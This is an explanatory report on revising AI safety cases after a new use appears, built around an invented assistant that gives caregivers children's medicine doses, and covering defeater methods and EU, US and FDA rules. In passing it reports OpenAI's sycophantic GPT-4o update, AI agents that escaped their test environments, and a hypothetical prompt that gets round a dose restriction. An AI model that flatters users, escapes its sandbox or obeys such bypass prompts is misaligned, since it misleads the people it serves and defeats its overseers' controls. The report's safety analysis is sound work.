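The interviews show that teenagers could find such services easily, but they don't show how many moved to them. The developers had a commercial interest in finding these users, and some of their sites were tiny. Seewa AI, which recruits on Reddit and Discord, had nearly 400 users, while Character.AI had excluded roughly 2 million users from chat. The number who moved matters because if half the teenagers went to services that were twice as harmful, the ban would have prevented no harm overall.

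Caregivers can use many other chatbots, and the invented company cannot see the answers they get there. Its refusal message is its last chance to influence what they do. The message could warn them that syrups come in different strengths and tell them to have the bottle and the baby's weight ready when they ring. That advice would still be useful if they ask another chatbot.

### Building a product for the new use

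A developer can instead accept that people want the new use and build a product for it. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026 as a separate space for health conversations. A dedicated product has a narrower operational design domain than a general assistant, so the developer can test it more thoroughly and ask users for information that would be out of place in an ordinary chat.

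The invented company could build a dose tool. Caregivers would choose the medicine and its strength from a list, enter the child's weight in kilograms or pounds, and tick any other medicines the child had taken that day. An ordinary program would calculate the dose, and the model would explain it. The form would address the three problems the pharmacist identified: confused units, confused strengths and the same ingredient taken twice. It would also bring new problems, such as caregivers picking the wrong bottle from the list, so the tool would need its own red-teaming and test set.

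Suppose the tool gives flawed answers to 0.5% of questions. If all 20,000 caregivers used it, they would receive 100 flawed answers a week. If 30% of them (6,000) stayed in ordinary chat and the company left that chat unchanged, they would receive about 360 flawed answers a week, and the 14,000 who used the tool would receive 70. Flawed answers to ordinary health questions would bring the total to 910, uncomfortably close to the limit. The assistant should therefore send dose questions to the tool instead of only advertising it.

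A dedicated product may also attract people who would otherwise have rung a pharmacist, and its official appearance may discourage them from checking the label. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the tool could handle 104,000 conversations a week before exceeding the allowance of 520 flawed answers. A successful launch could bring more conversations than that, so the company would need to monitor growth and perhaps admit users gradually.

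Building and testing the tool would probably take months, so the company would still need the restriction on under-twos in the meantime. Once the tool had passed its tests, the company could lift the restriction there and keep it in ordinary chat. The safety case would then have to make separate claims for the tool and for ordinary chat.

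## Revising the safety case

Even after the invented company stops giving doses for the youngest children, its safety case still describes the people asking health questions as adults asking about themselves, which is false for 20,000 conversations a week. The company has to find every claim that relied on this description and correct or withdraw it. Safety engineers do this by recording defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of a safety case, and resolving them one at a time.

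### Three kinds of defeater

Defeaters differ in which part of the argument they attack. Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, describe three types:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim itself is false.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from the evidence to the claim. The evidence may be sound and the claim still false.
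- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence.

Engineers use a notation in which rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless" and undermining defeaters begin with "But". Authors use these terms differently. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), for example, distinguishes only rebutting and undercutting defeaters. In this report, "undermining" also covers a doubt about an assumption.

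The caregivers' questions produce all three. This is the company's original argument, with the defeaters marked by arrows:

```
CLAIM  No more than 1,000 flawed health answers a week
  |      <- UNLESS the total is 1,680 (rebutting)
  |
STEP   The test questions resemble the real ones, so
  |    0.1% of 480,000 conversations = 480 flawed answers
  |      <- UNLESS caregivers ask questions unlike
  |         those in the test (undercutting)
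  |
  +-- EVIDENCE    10 flawed answers to 10,000 questions
  |
  +-- ASSUMPTION  The people asking are adults with
                  questions about their own health
                    <- BUT 4% of health conversations are
                       about children's doses (undermining)
```

The company found the undercutting and undermining defeaters through its analysis of traffic, but staff had grounds to rebut the claim only after the review of 400 conversations.

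The restriction on doses for under-twos removes the rebutting defeater by bringing the estimated total down to 780, so the claim is probably true again. But the original argument still doesn't establish it, because the test set contains no questions about older children, for whom caregivers still get doses.

### How much the old evidence is worth

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter method for building and challenging safety cases. One of its rules is that evidence must distinguish a claim from its opposite. If c is the claim and e is the evidence, they compare the chance of seeing e if c is true with the chance of seeing it if c is false. One way to express the comparison is

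(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that makes no difference and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the assistant handles children's doses well enough, and the company's evidence is that the assistant gave 10 flawed answers to 10,000 other health questions. The assistant could easily have scored this well whether or not it was good at children's doses. The measure is therefore about zero, and the test gives almost no support to the claim, despite its size and the excellent score.

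The 400 reviewed conversations are much more informative. The company can tolerate a failure rate of up to 2.6% on these questions, and 24 flawed answers in 400 are about 800 times as likely at a rate of 6% as at 2.6%, so the measure is close to −1. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on these chances, because most of them are guesses. They think an informal judgement of low, medium or high is useful enough.

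### Tracing a finding through the argument

The company first records what it found, including the size of the cluster, how staff sampled it and which version of the model gave the answers. It then looks for the assumption that the finding contradicts, which is easy if someone wrote the assumption down. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to write each step so that the supporting statements together guarantee the claim. Any gap then has to appear as a "side claim", an extra condition that someone can check. If engineers cannot yet fill the gap, they can insert an unsupported side claim as a reminder of it.

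Next, the company traces every claim that depends on the assumption. In Assurance 2.0, as Barrett and colleagues explain, when a claim loses its support, so does every claim above it, up to the main one. The same assumption may also appear in other branches. For instance, the company's privacy assessment might assume that users ask about themselves and conclude that the company stores no health data about children. Someone investigating wrong doses might not think to check the privacy assessment.

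Staff then investigate the defeater, with one of three results:

- They refute it. If the reviewers had found no flawed answers in 400, the claim would have stood. The company would still have to correct the assumption, because caregivers would still be asking about children.
- They sustain it, meaning that the doubt proves sound. If the defeater directly contradicts the claim, they mark the claim false. If it only removes the reason for believing the claim, they mark it unsupported.
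- They cannot tell. The claim then remains unsupported.

Applied strictly, this would leave a general assistant's safety case permanently unsupported, because traffic analysis always finds some uses that nobody has investigated. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for residual doubts as long as the developer has examined them and consciously decided to accept them. The early checks on a new cluster can serve as that examination for most uses.

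### What to do when the doubt is sound

The company has four ways to deal with a sustained defeater.

A developer can narrow the claim, for example to "no more than 1,000 flawed answers a week to adults asking about their own health". This takes five minutes and makes the claim true, but caregivers, whom the new claim excludes, still receive 1,200 flawed answers a week. A developer should narrow a claim only if it also stops serving the excluded use or covers that use with another claim.

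The company can add a mitigation, with evidence that it works. If it routes dose questions to a more careful model, the estimated total is 870. The company then needs evidence of how often that model fails and how many questions the classifier misses, and either figure could be wrong.

The company can accept a higher risk and say so, perhaps by raising the limit to 1,700. This could be reasonable if many caregivers had nowhere else to ask, since the assistant also gives them 18,800 sound answers a week. But the company earns revenue from a risk that children bear, so the people responsible for growth should not make this decision alone. The revised safety case should list the old and new limits, the reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it.

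Finally, the company can withdraw the claim. Any decision that relied on it, including the approval to release the product, then needs another justification. The company might let the service keep answering ordinary health questions while it finds one, but it would no longer have grounds to say that the service stays under 1,000.

### The argument with the restriction in place

During the ten weeks before the retrained model is ready, the company combines a mitigation with a more detailed argument. Suppose it has tested the restriction on 300 questions through each product surface and received no numeric doses for children under two.

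```
CLAIM  No more than 1,000 flawed health answers a week
  |
STEP   480 + 300 + 0 = 780, and the three groups below
  |    cover all health conversations
  |
  +-- Ordinary health questions: about 480
  |     EVIDENCE    10 flawed answers to 10,000 questions
  |     ASSUMPTION  The real questions resemble these
  |
  +-- Doses for children aged two or over: about 300
  |     EVIDENCE    6 flawed answers in 280 conversations
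  |
  +-- Doses for children under two: none given
        EVIDENCE    No doses in 300 questions per surface
        ASSUMPTION  Caregivers give the child's true age
```

The main claim has not changed, but readers can now see which numbers support it. The weakest number is the 300 for older children. Until staff have reviewed more of those conversations, the company should record the uncertainty as an accepted residual doubt.

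The side claim that the three groups cover everything is doubtful. Microsoft's study of Copilot makes it likely that people are also asking about an elderly parent's tablets, and the old test set may not cover those questions either.

### The argument with a tested model

When the retrained model is ready, the company wants to lift the restriction and answer all 20,000 conversations. If r is the failure rate on dose questions, the claim requires

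480 + 20,000r ≤ 1,000

so r can be at most 520/20,000, the same 2.6% as before.

The company has to show that the rate is below 2.6% after allowing for sampling error. With 300 test questions, it could accept only two flawed answers, because three would put the top of the 95% interval at 2.9%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass that test only about 42% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the company could accept up to 16 flawed answers, and the same model would pass about 97% of the time. About 300 of those 1,000 questions would concern children under two, so the company could also check its 3.7% limit for that age group.

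The ordinary health questions need testing again too, since the old result describes the old model. Suppose the company runs the larger test that retraining called for, with 50,000 questions, and the failure rate is still 0.1%. The second revision looks like this:

```
CLAIM  No more than 1,000 flawed health answers a week
  |
STEP   480 + 200 = 680, and the two groups below
  |    cover all health conversations
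  |
  +-- Ordinary health questions: about 480
  |     EVIDENCE    New model: 50 flawed answers
  |                 to 50,000 questions
  |     ASSUMPTION  The real questions resemble these
  |
  +-- Children's doses, all ages: about 200
        EVIDENCE    New model: 10 flawed answers to
                    1,000 sealed questions from the cluster
        ASSUMPTION  Caregivers keep asking similar
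                    questions, in similar numbers
```

This is a much stronger argument than the one for the restriction. The 95% ranges are about 360 to 630 for ordinary questions and 110 to 370 for doses, so even if both rates were at the top of their ranges, the total would be about 1,000. The argument also no longer depends on caregivers telling the truth about a child's age.

Even if none of the 1,000 dose answers contained a dangerous overdose, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 60 dangerous answers a week. So the company needs a separate claim about overdoses, supported by the hard test set and by a program that checks the arithmetic.

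### Which doubts to investigate first

A safety case usually has more open doubts than staff can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest an order for investigating them, using a hypothetical argument about AI-enabled cyber attacks. In this argument, the developer claims it could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days: one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down.

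Two defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case, could require its revision. The first is that attackers have sometimes kept new kinds of attack hidden for many weeks, which casts doubt on the claim that new attacks would be detected within a day. The second, a hypothetical one, is evidence that managers would ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure to keep the system online.

Barrett and colleagues would first investigate any doubt about the logic of the argument, then any that could force wide changes to the argument or the system, since those changes might make other investigations pointless. They rank the rest by a score:

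score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the defeater is sound, and impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if staff refuted it. Effort is the work needed to determine whether the defeater is sound, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer chooses the weights, w₁ to w₃. With invented values and equal weights, late detection scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38 and the ignored shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85, so staff would investigate late detection first.

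The impact values are so small that they barely affect these scores. Without them, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how much the weights change the result.

More seriously, the score ignores how much harm would follow if the doubt were sound. Suppose the invented company suspects that answers often omit a reminder to read the label (probability 0.8, effort 0.2) and that they occasionally give ten times the right dose (probability 0.1, effort 0.5). Probability divided by effort gives the missing reminder a score of 4 and the tenfold overdose 0.2. The company should multiply the probability by a rating for harm, or simply investigate possible overdoses first.

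The probabilities are hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts such as economists and futurists. Each copy estimated how likely each of eight defeaters was to be sound, then revised its estimates after seeing the others'. Seven of the eight averages fell between 62% and 73%, too close together to help much in deciding what to investigate first. Repeated runs gave similar results, but copies of one model may share the same mistakes.

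Many safety practitioners distrust numerical scores. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed about how they gain confidence in safety cases had negative views of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive view. A score can still help start a discussion about priorities, as long as nobody treats it as a measurement.

Barrett and colleagues also propose adding "contextual doubt" to the residual doubts that Assurance 2.0 recognises. It covers outside changes that a developer cannot control, such as caregivers starting to ask for doses. Monitoring after release can reduce this doubt, but a developer cannot be sure that its monitoring will detect something new. The invented company could make that uncertainty explicit by adding a claim, for instance that it will detect any new health use before that use reaches 10,000 conversations a week. It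 could test the claim by inserting artificial conversations about an unfamiliar use into a copy of its traffic.

### A checklist of defeaters

Staff who look for defeaters without a checklist tend to find the kinds they already know. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They searched 20 years of literature for published safety arguments that included defeaters. They found six in 10 papers, including some of their own work on drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories. The examples below apply these categories to the invented company.

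| Category | What is wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The reasoning is faulty | "Nobody has complained, so the doses are right" |
| Contextual | Conditions in use differ from those assumed | Caregivers ask about children |
| Evidence validity | The data or tests are unreliable or incomplete | The test set has no children's doses |
| Requirements | A rule is missing, unclear or out of date | No rule tells the assistant to ask for the syrup's strength |
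| Structural | The design has no backup, or one fault causes several failures | One classifier both withholds doses and counts the leaks |
| Adversarial | Someone deliberately causes a failure | Someone publishes a prompt that gets round the restriction |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge is missing, or events are random or unforeseen | Nobody knows which new use will appear next |

The arrival of the caregivers fits at least three categories. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, that the sample is small, and that a fixed list may discourage people from thinking of new problems. Their contextual defeaters include faults, human errors, configuration mistakes, monitoring failures and environmental conditions such as wind. None of these describes a new group of users with a legitimate purpose, so a reviewer who relied on the list might miss the caregivers. The checklist by Barrett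 and colleagues, written for frontier AI, covers unpredictable uses and unknown users, but its examples mostly concern misuse.

### Defeater Cards

Staff who find a defeater need to record it so that others can understand it a year later. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form in *Defeater Cards*. They reviewed 46 papers on defeaters and related documentation and derived 16 criteria for a good record, such as stating who found the problem, which version of the system it affects and what risk remains after the fix. The card organises this information under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how.

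Two case studies applied the form to a drone's collision-avoidance system and to a circuit made of DNA. Neither involved a language model. In the drone example, the safety argument assumed that combining several sensors made detection more reliable. The card records that badly calibrated sensors could instead amplify one another's errors.

The drone card also shows that using a form does not guarantee a complete fix or consistent records. The card lists radar clutter among the causes of missed obstacles, but the proposed fix only stops the optical sensor from pointing towards the sun. The affected claim also has different numbers in the card and the paper's text, which would make it harder to trace. Gohar and colleagues present the two examples as a first demonstration and leave user studies for later.

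Here is a card for the invented company, filled in while the restriction is in place. It omits a few fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name, type and status | Children's doses; contextual; mitigated for now, retraining under way |
| What: affected parts | The assumption about users, the estimate of 480 flawed answers, and the main claim |
| What: description | Unless caregivers ask about children's doses, which the test set does not cover |
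| What: source | Traffic analysis, then a review of 400 random conversations |
| Why: rationale | The assistant gave flawed answers in 24 of the 400 (6%) |
| Why: assumptions | The reviewers marked correctly, and the sampled week was typical |
| Why: severity | High: about 1,200 flawed answers a week before the restriction, some of them possible overdoses |
| Who | Trained reviewers and a paediatric pharmacist, with software to find the cluster |
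| When | After release; continuous, and probably worse in winter |
| Where | Health answers in the app, the API and voice mode |
| How: mitigation | No numeric doses for children under two |
| How: reliability | No doses in 300 test questions on each surface, so probably fewer than 1% get through |
| How: limitations | Turns away 6,000 caregivers a week, most of whom would have received a sound answer |
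| How: remaining risks | False ages, and an uncertain failure rate for older children |
| How: reopen when | The estimated total passes 900, or the ten weeks end |

The entry on when to reopen the case is the most useful. Without it, the card could stay marked "mitigated" even if the number of caregivers doubled.

Cards are also worth keeping for doubts that staff dismiss. If the company had refuted this doubt when the cluster had 20,000 conversations a week, someone reviewing the cluster a year later, when it had 60,000 a week, would need to know why. But writing a card for each of several thousand clusters would take more time than the safety team has. A single line is enough for most clusters, and only those that go to expert review need a full card.

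### Cases written to justify a decision

Critics argue that a developer decides to release a product and then writes a safety case to justify it. Safety engineers have long called this problem "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues use the term for cases that rubber-stamp a safety argument, and they think much current work on frontier AI could have the same problem. They discuss two critics from the AI field. Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing.

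Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms apply to safety cases done badly, not to those that engineers maintain throughout a system's life. This is a good answer to the claim that testing can stop, but a weaker one to the worry about biased reasoning, because a company can update a safety case for years and still look only for evidence that supports it. Gohar and colleagues, in their 2025 taxonomy, note that investigators have partly linked several aviation incidents to defective safety cases, so established industries have not solved the problem either.

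Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer's own staff will tend to argue for safety, and propose having other people argue against them. The team first looks for flaws in its own case, followed by colleagues who did not write it and then by outsiders. The team revises the case after each round. They cite an example in which outside reviewers of a missile-defence system found that it could launch by accident. Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, where the biases of prosecution and defence roughly cancel out. But a trial also has an independent judge, whereas the executives who read a company's safety case usually want to release the product. Outside challengers therefore need access to the evidence and some way to make their objections count, such as the right to publish them.

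Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing a counter-case, a full argument that the main claim is false. A challenger to the invented company's case for its restricted service might start with the estimate of 780 flawed answers a week, then add the 150 that false ages could cause and 60 for doses that get past the restriction. The total would be 990, and one more week of 5% growth in caregivers' questions would put it over 1,000. The company's own diagram doesn't show how narrow the margin is.

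Developers can use even the search for defeaters to justify a decision. Gohar and colleagues warn in *Defeater Cards* of "defeater hacking", where a developer lists minor doubts that it can easily refute and leaves out the serious ones. This would be especially tempting if refuting a doubt made the case count as stronger than it was before the doubt was raised. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether it should. A sensible rule is to raise confidence only when the investigation produces new evidence, such as the results of testing the model on 1,000 dose questions, and not when a developer explains away a doubt that nobody seriously held.

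### Many small revisions

Another objection is that frequent revision can hide a growing risk. If the company raised its limit by 10% in each of five revisions, the limit would rise from 1,000 to about 1,610, but each reviewer would see only a 10% change. Doubts accepted at each revision can add up in the same way.

Revising less often would make this worse. If the company had never revised its original safety case, the document would still estimate 480 flawed answers a week when the real number was about 1,680. The better remedy is to compare every version with the original. All figures here are invented.

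| Version | Limit | Estimated flawed answers a week | Caregivers refused a dose each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as written | 1,000 | 480 | 0 |
| Original, with caregivers counted | 1,000 | 1,680 | 0 |
| With the restriction | 1,000 | 780 | 6,000 |
| With the tested model | 1,000 | 680 | 0 |

The table shows that the final version allows no more risk than the original did, although the service gives about 200 more flawed answers a week than the company first estimated. With the last column included, the company cannot present the restriction as having only benefits.

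Staff should recalculate the total from current figures at each revision, because adjusting the previous total carries old errors forward. They should also list every doubt the company has accepted since the first version. Any change to the limit should require separate approval from someone who sees the whole table, so that nobody can raise the limit as a minor edit.

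## Rules that require an assessment to be reopened

The invented company chose to reopen its safety case when it found caregivers asking for children's doses, but few rules would have required it to. Most require a new assessment when a developer releases a more capable model, alters an existing one or learns of an injury. The company's model had not changed and nobody had reported an injury, so a rule is relevant here only if a change in use alone triggers a new assessment.

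### The EU's Code of Practice

Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a change in how a model is used can be enough to require reopening its assessment. The chapter covers "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that stems from the abilities of the most advanced models. A developer that signs the code commits to preparing a Model Report for the European Commission's AI Office before releasing such a model (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Like a safety case, the report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

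Measure 7.2 requires the report to include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also describe how it expects people to use the model and explain its assumptions about use. A signatory should therefore have its deployment assumptions in writing before release.

Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor a model for as long as it is on the market, partly to find out whether the report needs an update. A developer that runs its own products on the model has to monitor it there too. The suggested methods include collecting user feedback, watching public forums for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Developers have to consider these methods but need not use all of them, so traffic analysis like Anthropic's is optional.

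Under Measure 7.6, the developer has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The chapter gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will.
- People's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially, or will.
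- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because its tests are a poor guide to real behaviour.

A change in use is therefore a ground for an update even if the model is the same, though the wording is ambiguous. A developer could read each example as sufficient on its own, or could claim that a change in use counts only if it also weakens the justification. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) takes the first view and lists a substantial change in the model's application as a reason to repeat the full assessment. The second reading seems more practical, because people constantly find new uses for a general model and most of them don't affect systemic risk.

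The developer must base the update on a new full assessment, but may reuse any parts of the previous one that still hold. If the risks are unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the update before it releases the change, but one that discovers a change in use has a vaguer deadline of "a reasonable amount of time". After approving the updated report, the developer has five business days to give it to the AI Office. It can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. A company that spent four months approving an update would not obviously have missed a deadline.

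Developers also have to send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, tends to do and has access to) have not changed. Changes in use are not on that list, so a developer that had failed to notice a new use could skip the scheduled review that might have revealed it.

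### Who has to comply, and what the Commission has done

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In a statement reproduced with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs said they had drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. The signatories listed on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in July 2025 that Meta had said it would not sign.

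The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some questions concerned how developers monitor models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

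In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A regulator that learns of such incidents from the press is unlikely to notice a less conspicuous change in use, such as caregivers starting to ask about fever syrup.

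In practice, the trigger for changed use depends on the developer noticing the change and admitting that it matters. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter that similarly complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. That would require staff, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. The public can check even less, because developers have to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only under limited conditions, according to CSET.

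### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Before selling such a system, the provider carries out or obtains a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents define the intended purpose. If users find another purpose by themselves, the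 provider has not modified the system and needs no new assessment.

Other duties do cover changes in use. Article 9 requires the provider to keep managing risks throughout the system's life, including risks that appear in its monitoring data. Some organisations that use high-risk systems, such as public bodies, also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Uuk notes that they have to update this assessment if relevant elements change during use. These include the groups of people the system is likely to affect, so a public body that started using a system on children could have to reassess it even if the system itself had not changed. This duty falls on the organisation using the system, not its developer.

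### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. The transparency report lists the model's intended uses, but the law does not require developers to revise it when people find other uses.

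A developer has 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer can meet this reporting duty without repeating its risk assessment.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires a new assessment solely because an unchanged model is used in a new way.

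### Company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. All three base the safeguards they require mainly on capability, so a model that crosses a defined threshold needs stronger safeguards, whoever is using it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to covering deployment as well. It extends to significant changes in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if they make an earlier risk report no longer reasonably applicable. But the examples are all decisions by OpenAI. Users also change the conditions when they start asking different questions, and the framework does not list this as a trigger.

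The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for revising safety cases after release as the company's threat models change. A new use could lead to a revision if it suggested a new route to severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, relies partly on Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports give staff a regular chance to notice changes in use, although they are about catastrophic risk.

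| Trigger | Where it applies | What the developer has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater capability | EU Code; all three company frameworks | Assess the risks again and strengthen safeguards if needed | Under the Code, before releasing a deliberate change |
| A changed model | EU Code; AI Act (high-risk systems); SB 53; RAISE Act; OpenAI's framework | Update the Model Report, obtain a new conformity assessment or publish a new transparency report, depending on the rule | Generally by the time of release |
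| An incident | EU Code; SB 53; RAISE Act | Report it and, under the Code, update the Model Report if it undermines the justification | 2 to 15 days under the Code, usually 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Changed use of the same model | EU Code | Update the Model Report if the change undermines the justification | "A reasonable amount of time" |

### Medical devices

Medical device regulators have long had a rule that applies to changes in use. In the United States, many devices reach the market through a notification to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), known as a 510(k). The regulation 21 CFR 807.81 requires a new notification before a major change in a device's intended use, even if the device stays the same. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a new patient population is likely to require a new notification. A company with clearance for a dose calculator for adults would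 therefore probably have to submit evidence about children before selling it for use with children.

The trigger depends on what the company intends, which may differ from what users do. Under the FDA's 2021 amendment to its definition of intended use, a company does not intend a new use of its approved device merely because it knows health professionals are using the device that way. Doctors can continue that use, and the company needs no new submission as long as it does not promote the use.

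The EU's Medical Device Regulation focuses more on what happens after sale. Its rules on clinical follow-up require manufacturers to look for systematic misuse or off-label use to verify that the intended purpose is correct. A developer does something similar when it analyses traffic for new uses, but for a device manufacturer this search is a legal duty with a stated aim.

The same duty would be hard to apply to a general assistant, because a developer that describes the assistant's purpose as "answering questions" could claim that it had intended every new use.

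### OpenAI's launch criteria after the GPT-4o update

A developer can also change its own rules when it learns that use has shifted. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) explains what went wrong.

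OpenAI's automated tests and trials with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. None of its tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

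The company responded by saying its safety review would treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and trial users liked the new model. It also planned to test for sycophancy before release. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

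These are sensible changes, and OpenAI deserves credit for naming the shift in use as one of its main lessons. But the shift had been under way for months, and OpenAI publicly revised its criteria only after an update had failed. The new criteria also apply only at launch, so if people take up another sensitive use between launches, they do not require anyone to look at it until the next model is ready. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so the wait might be only two or three months, but it would be longer at a company that updates its models less often.

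### Would any rule have covered the caregivers?

Suppose the invented company has signed the EU Code, sells its assistant in California and New York, and trains its models on a scale that brings it under all these rules. Caregivers asking about children have made an assumption about users false, but this probably does not set off the Code's trigger for changed use, because the Model Report has to justify only systemic risks and wrong doses are unlikely to be one. The chapter always requires developers to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

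Developers also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, and the chapter counts a large number of users as a possible source of risk. A company could therefore argue that 1,200 flawed answers a week belong in the report. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older, weaker models also get children's doses wrong, probably more often.

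If a wrong dose seriously harmed a child's health, the Code would require the company to report it within 15 days of becoming aware of its model's involvement, or within 10 days if the child died. But the company would rarely learn that a child had received the wrong dose. The state laws would probably not apply even if children were harmed. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and overdoses in separate families are not a single incident. The company frameworks described above would not require action either.

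Medical-device law could apply if the company built the dose tool and offered it to caregivers, because the company would then intend that use. This gives the company an incentive not to build a safer, dedicated tool, because it might face a regulatory review for doing so but not for leaving the same questions to a general assistant that answers them badly.

No outside rule would have required action in time, so the company would have needed its own rule. Suppose the cluster had grown by 5% a week from the start. All the figures below are invented.

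| Week | Dose conversations a week | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | The cluster is still small |
| 19 | 5,000 | The cluster reaches 1% of health conversations |
| 26 | 7,100 | A six-monthly review would find about 910 flawed health answers a week, just within the limit |
| 31 | 9,100 | The service has passed its limit of 1,000 |
| 47 | 20,000 | The company finds the cluster |
| 52 | 25,000 | An annual review would take place |

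An annual review would have come about 21 weeks after the service passed its limit. A six-monthly review would have come in time, but it would have helped only if staff had noticed that the assumption about users was false even though the total still looked acceptable.

The company could have done better by copying Measure 7.2 and writing down the conditions that would undermine its safety case. A condition naming children's doses would have required someone to foresee them, but the company could instead have agreed to review any cluster that its test set did not cover once that cluster reached 1% of health conversations. Provided it analysed its traffic often enough to notice, this would have led to a review in week 19, about 12 weeks before the service passed its limit. Some clusters that met the condition would turn out to be harmless, and the company would have to review a few hundred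 conversations each time to find out.

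## Measuring whether the risk fell

After the hypothetical company changes its assistant, it has to check whether caregivers are safer. It can measure the failure rate, the number of flawed answers, or the harm those answers cause. One of these measures can improve while another gets worse.

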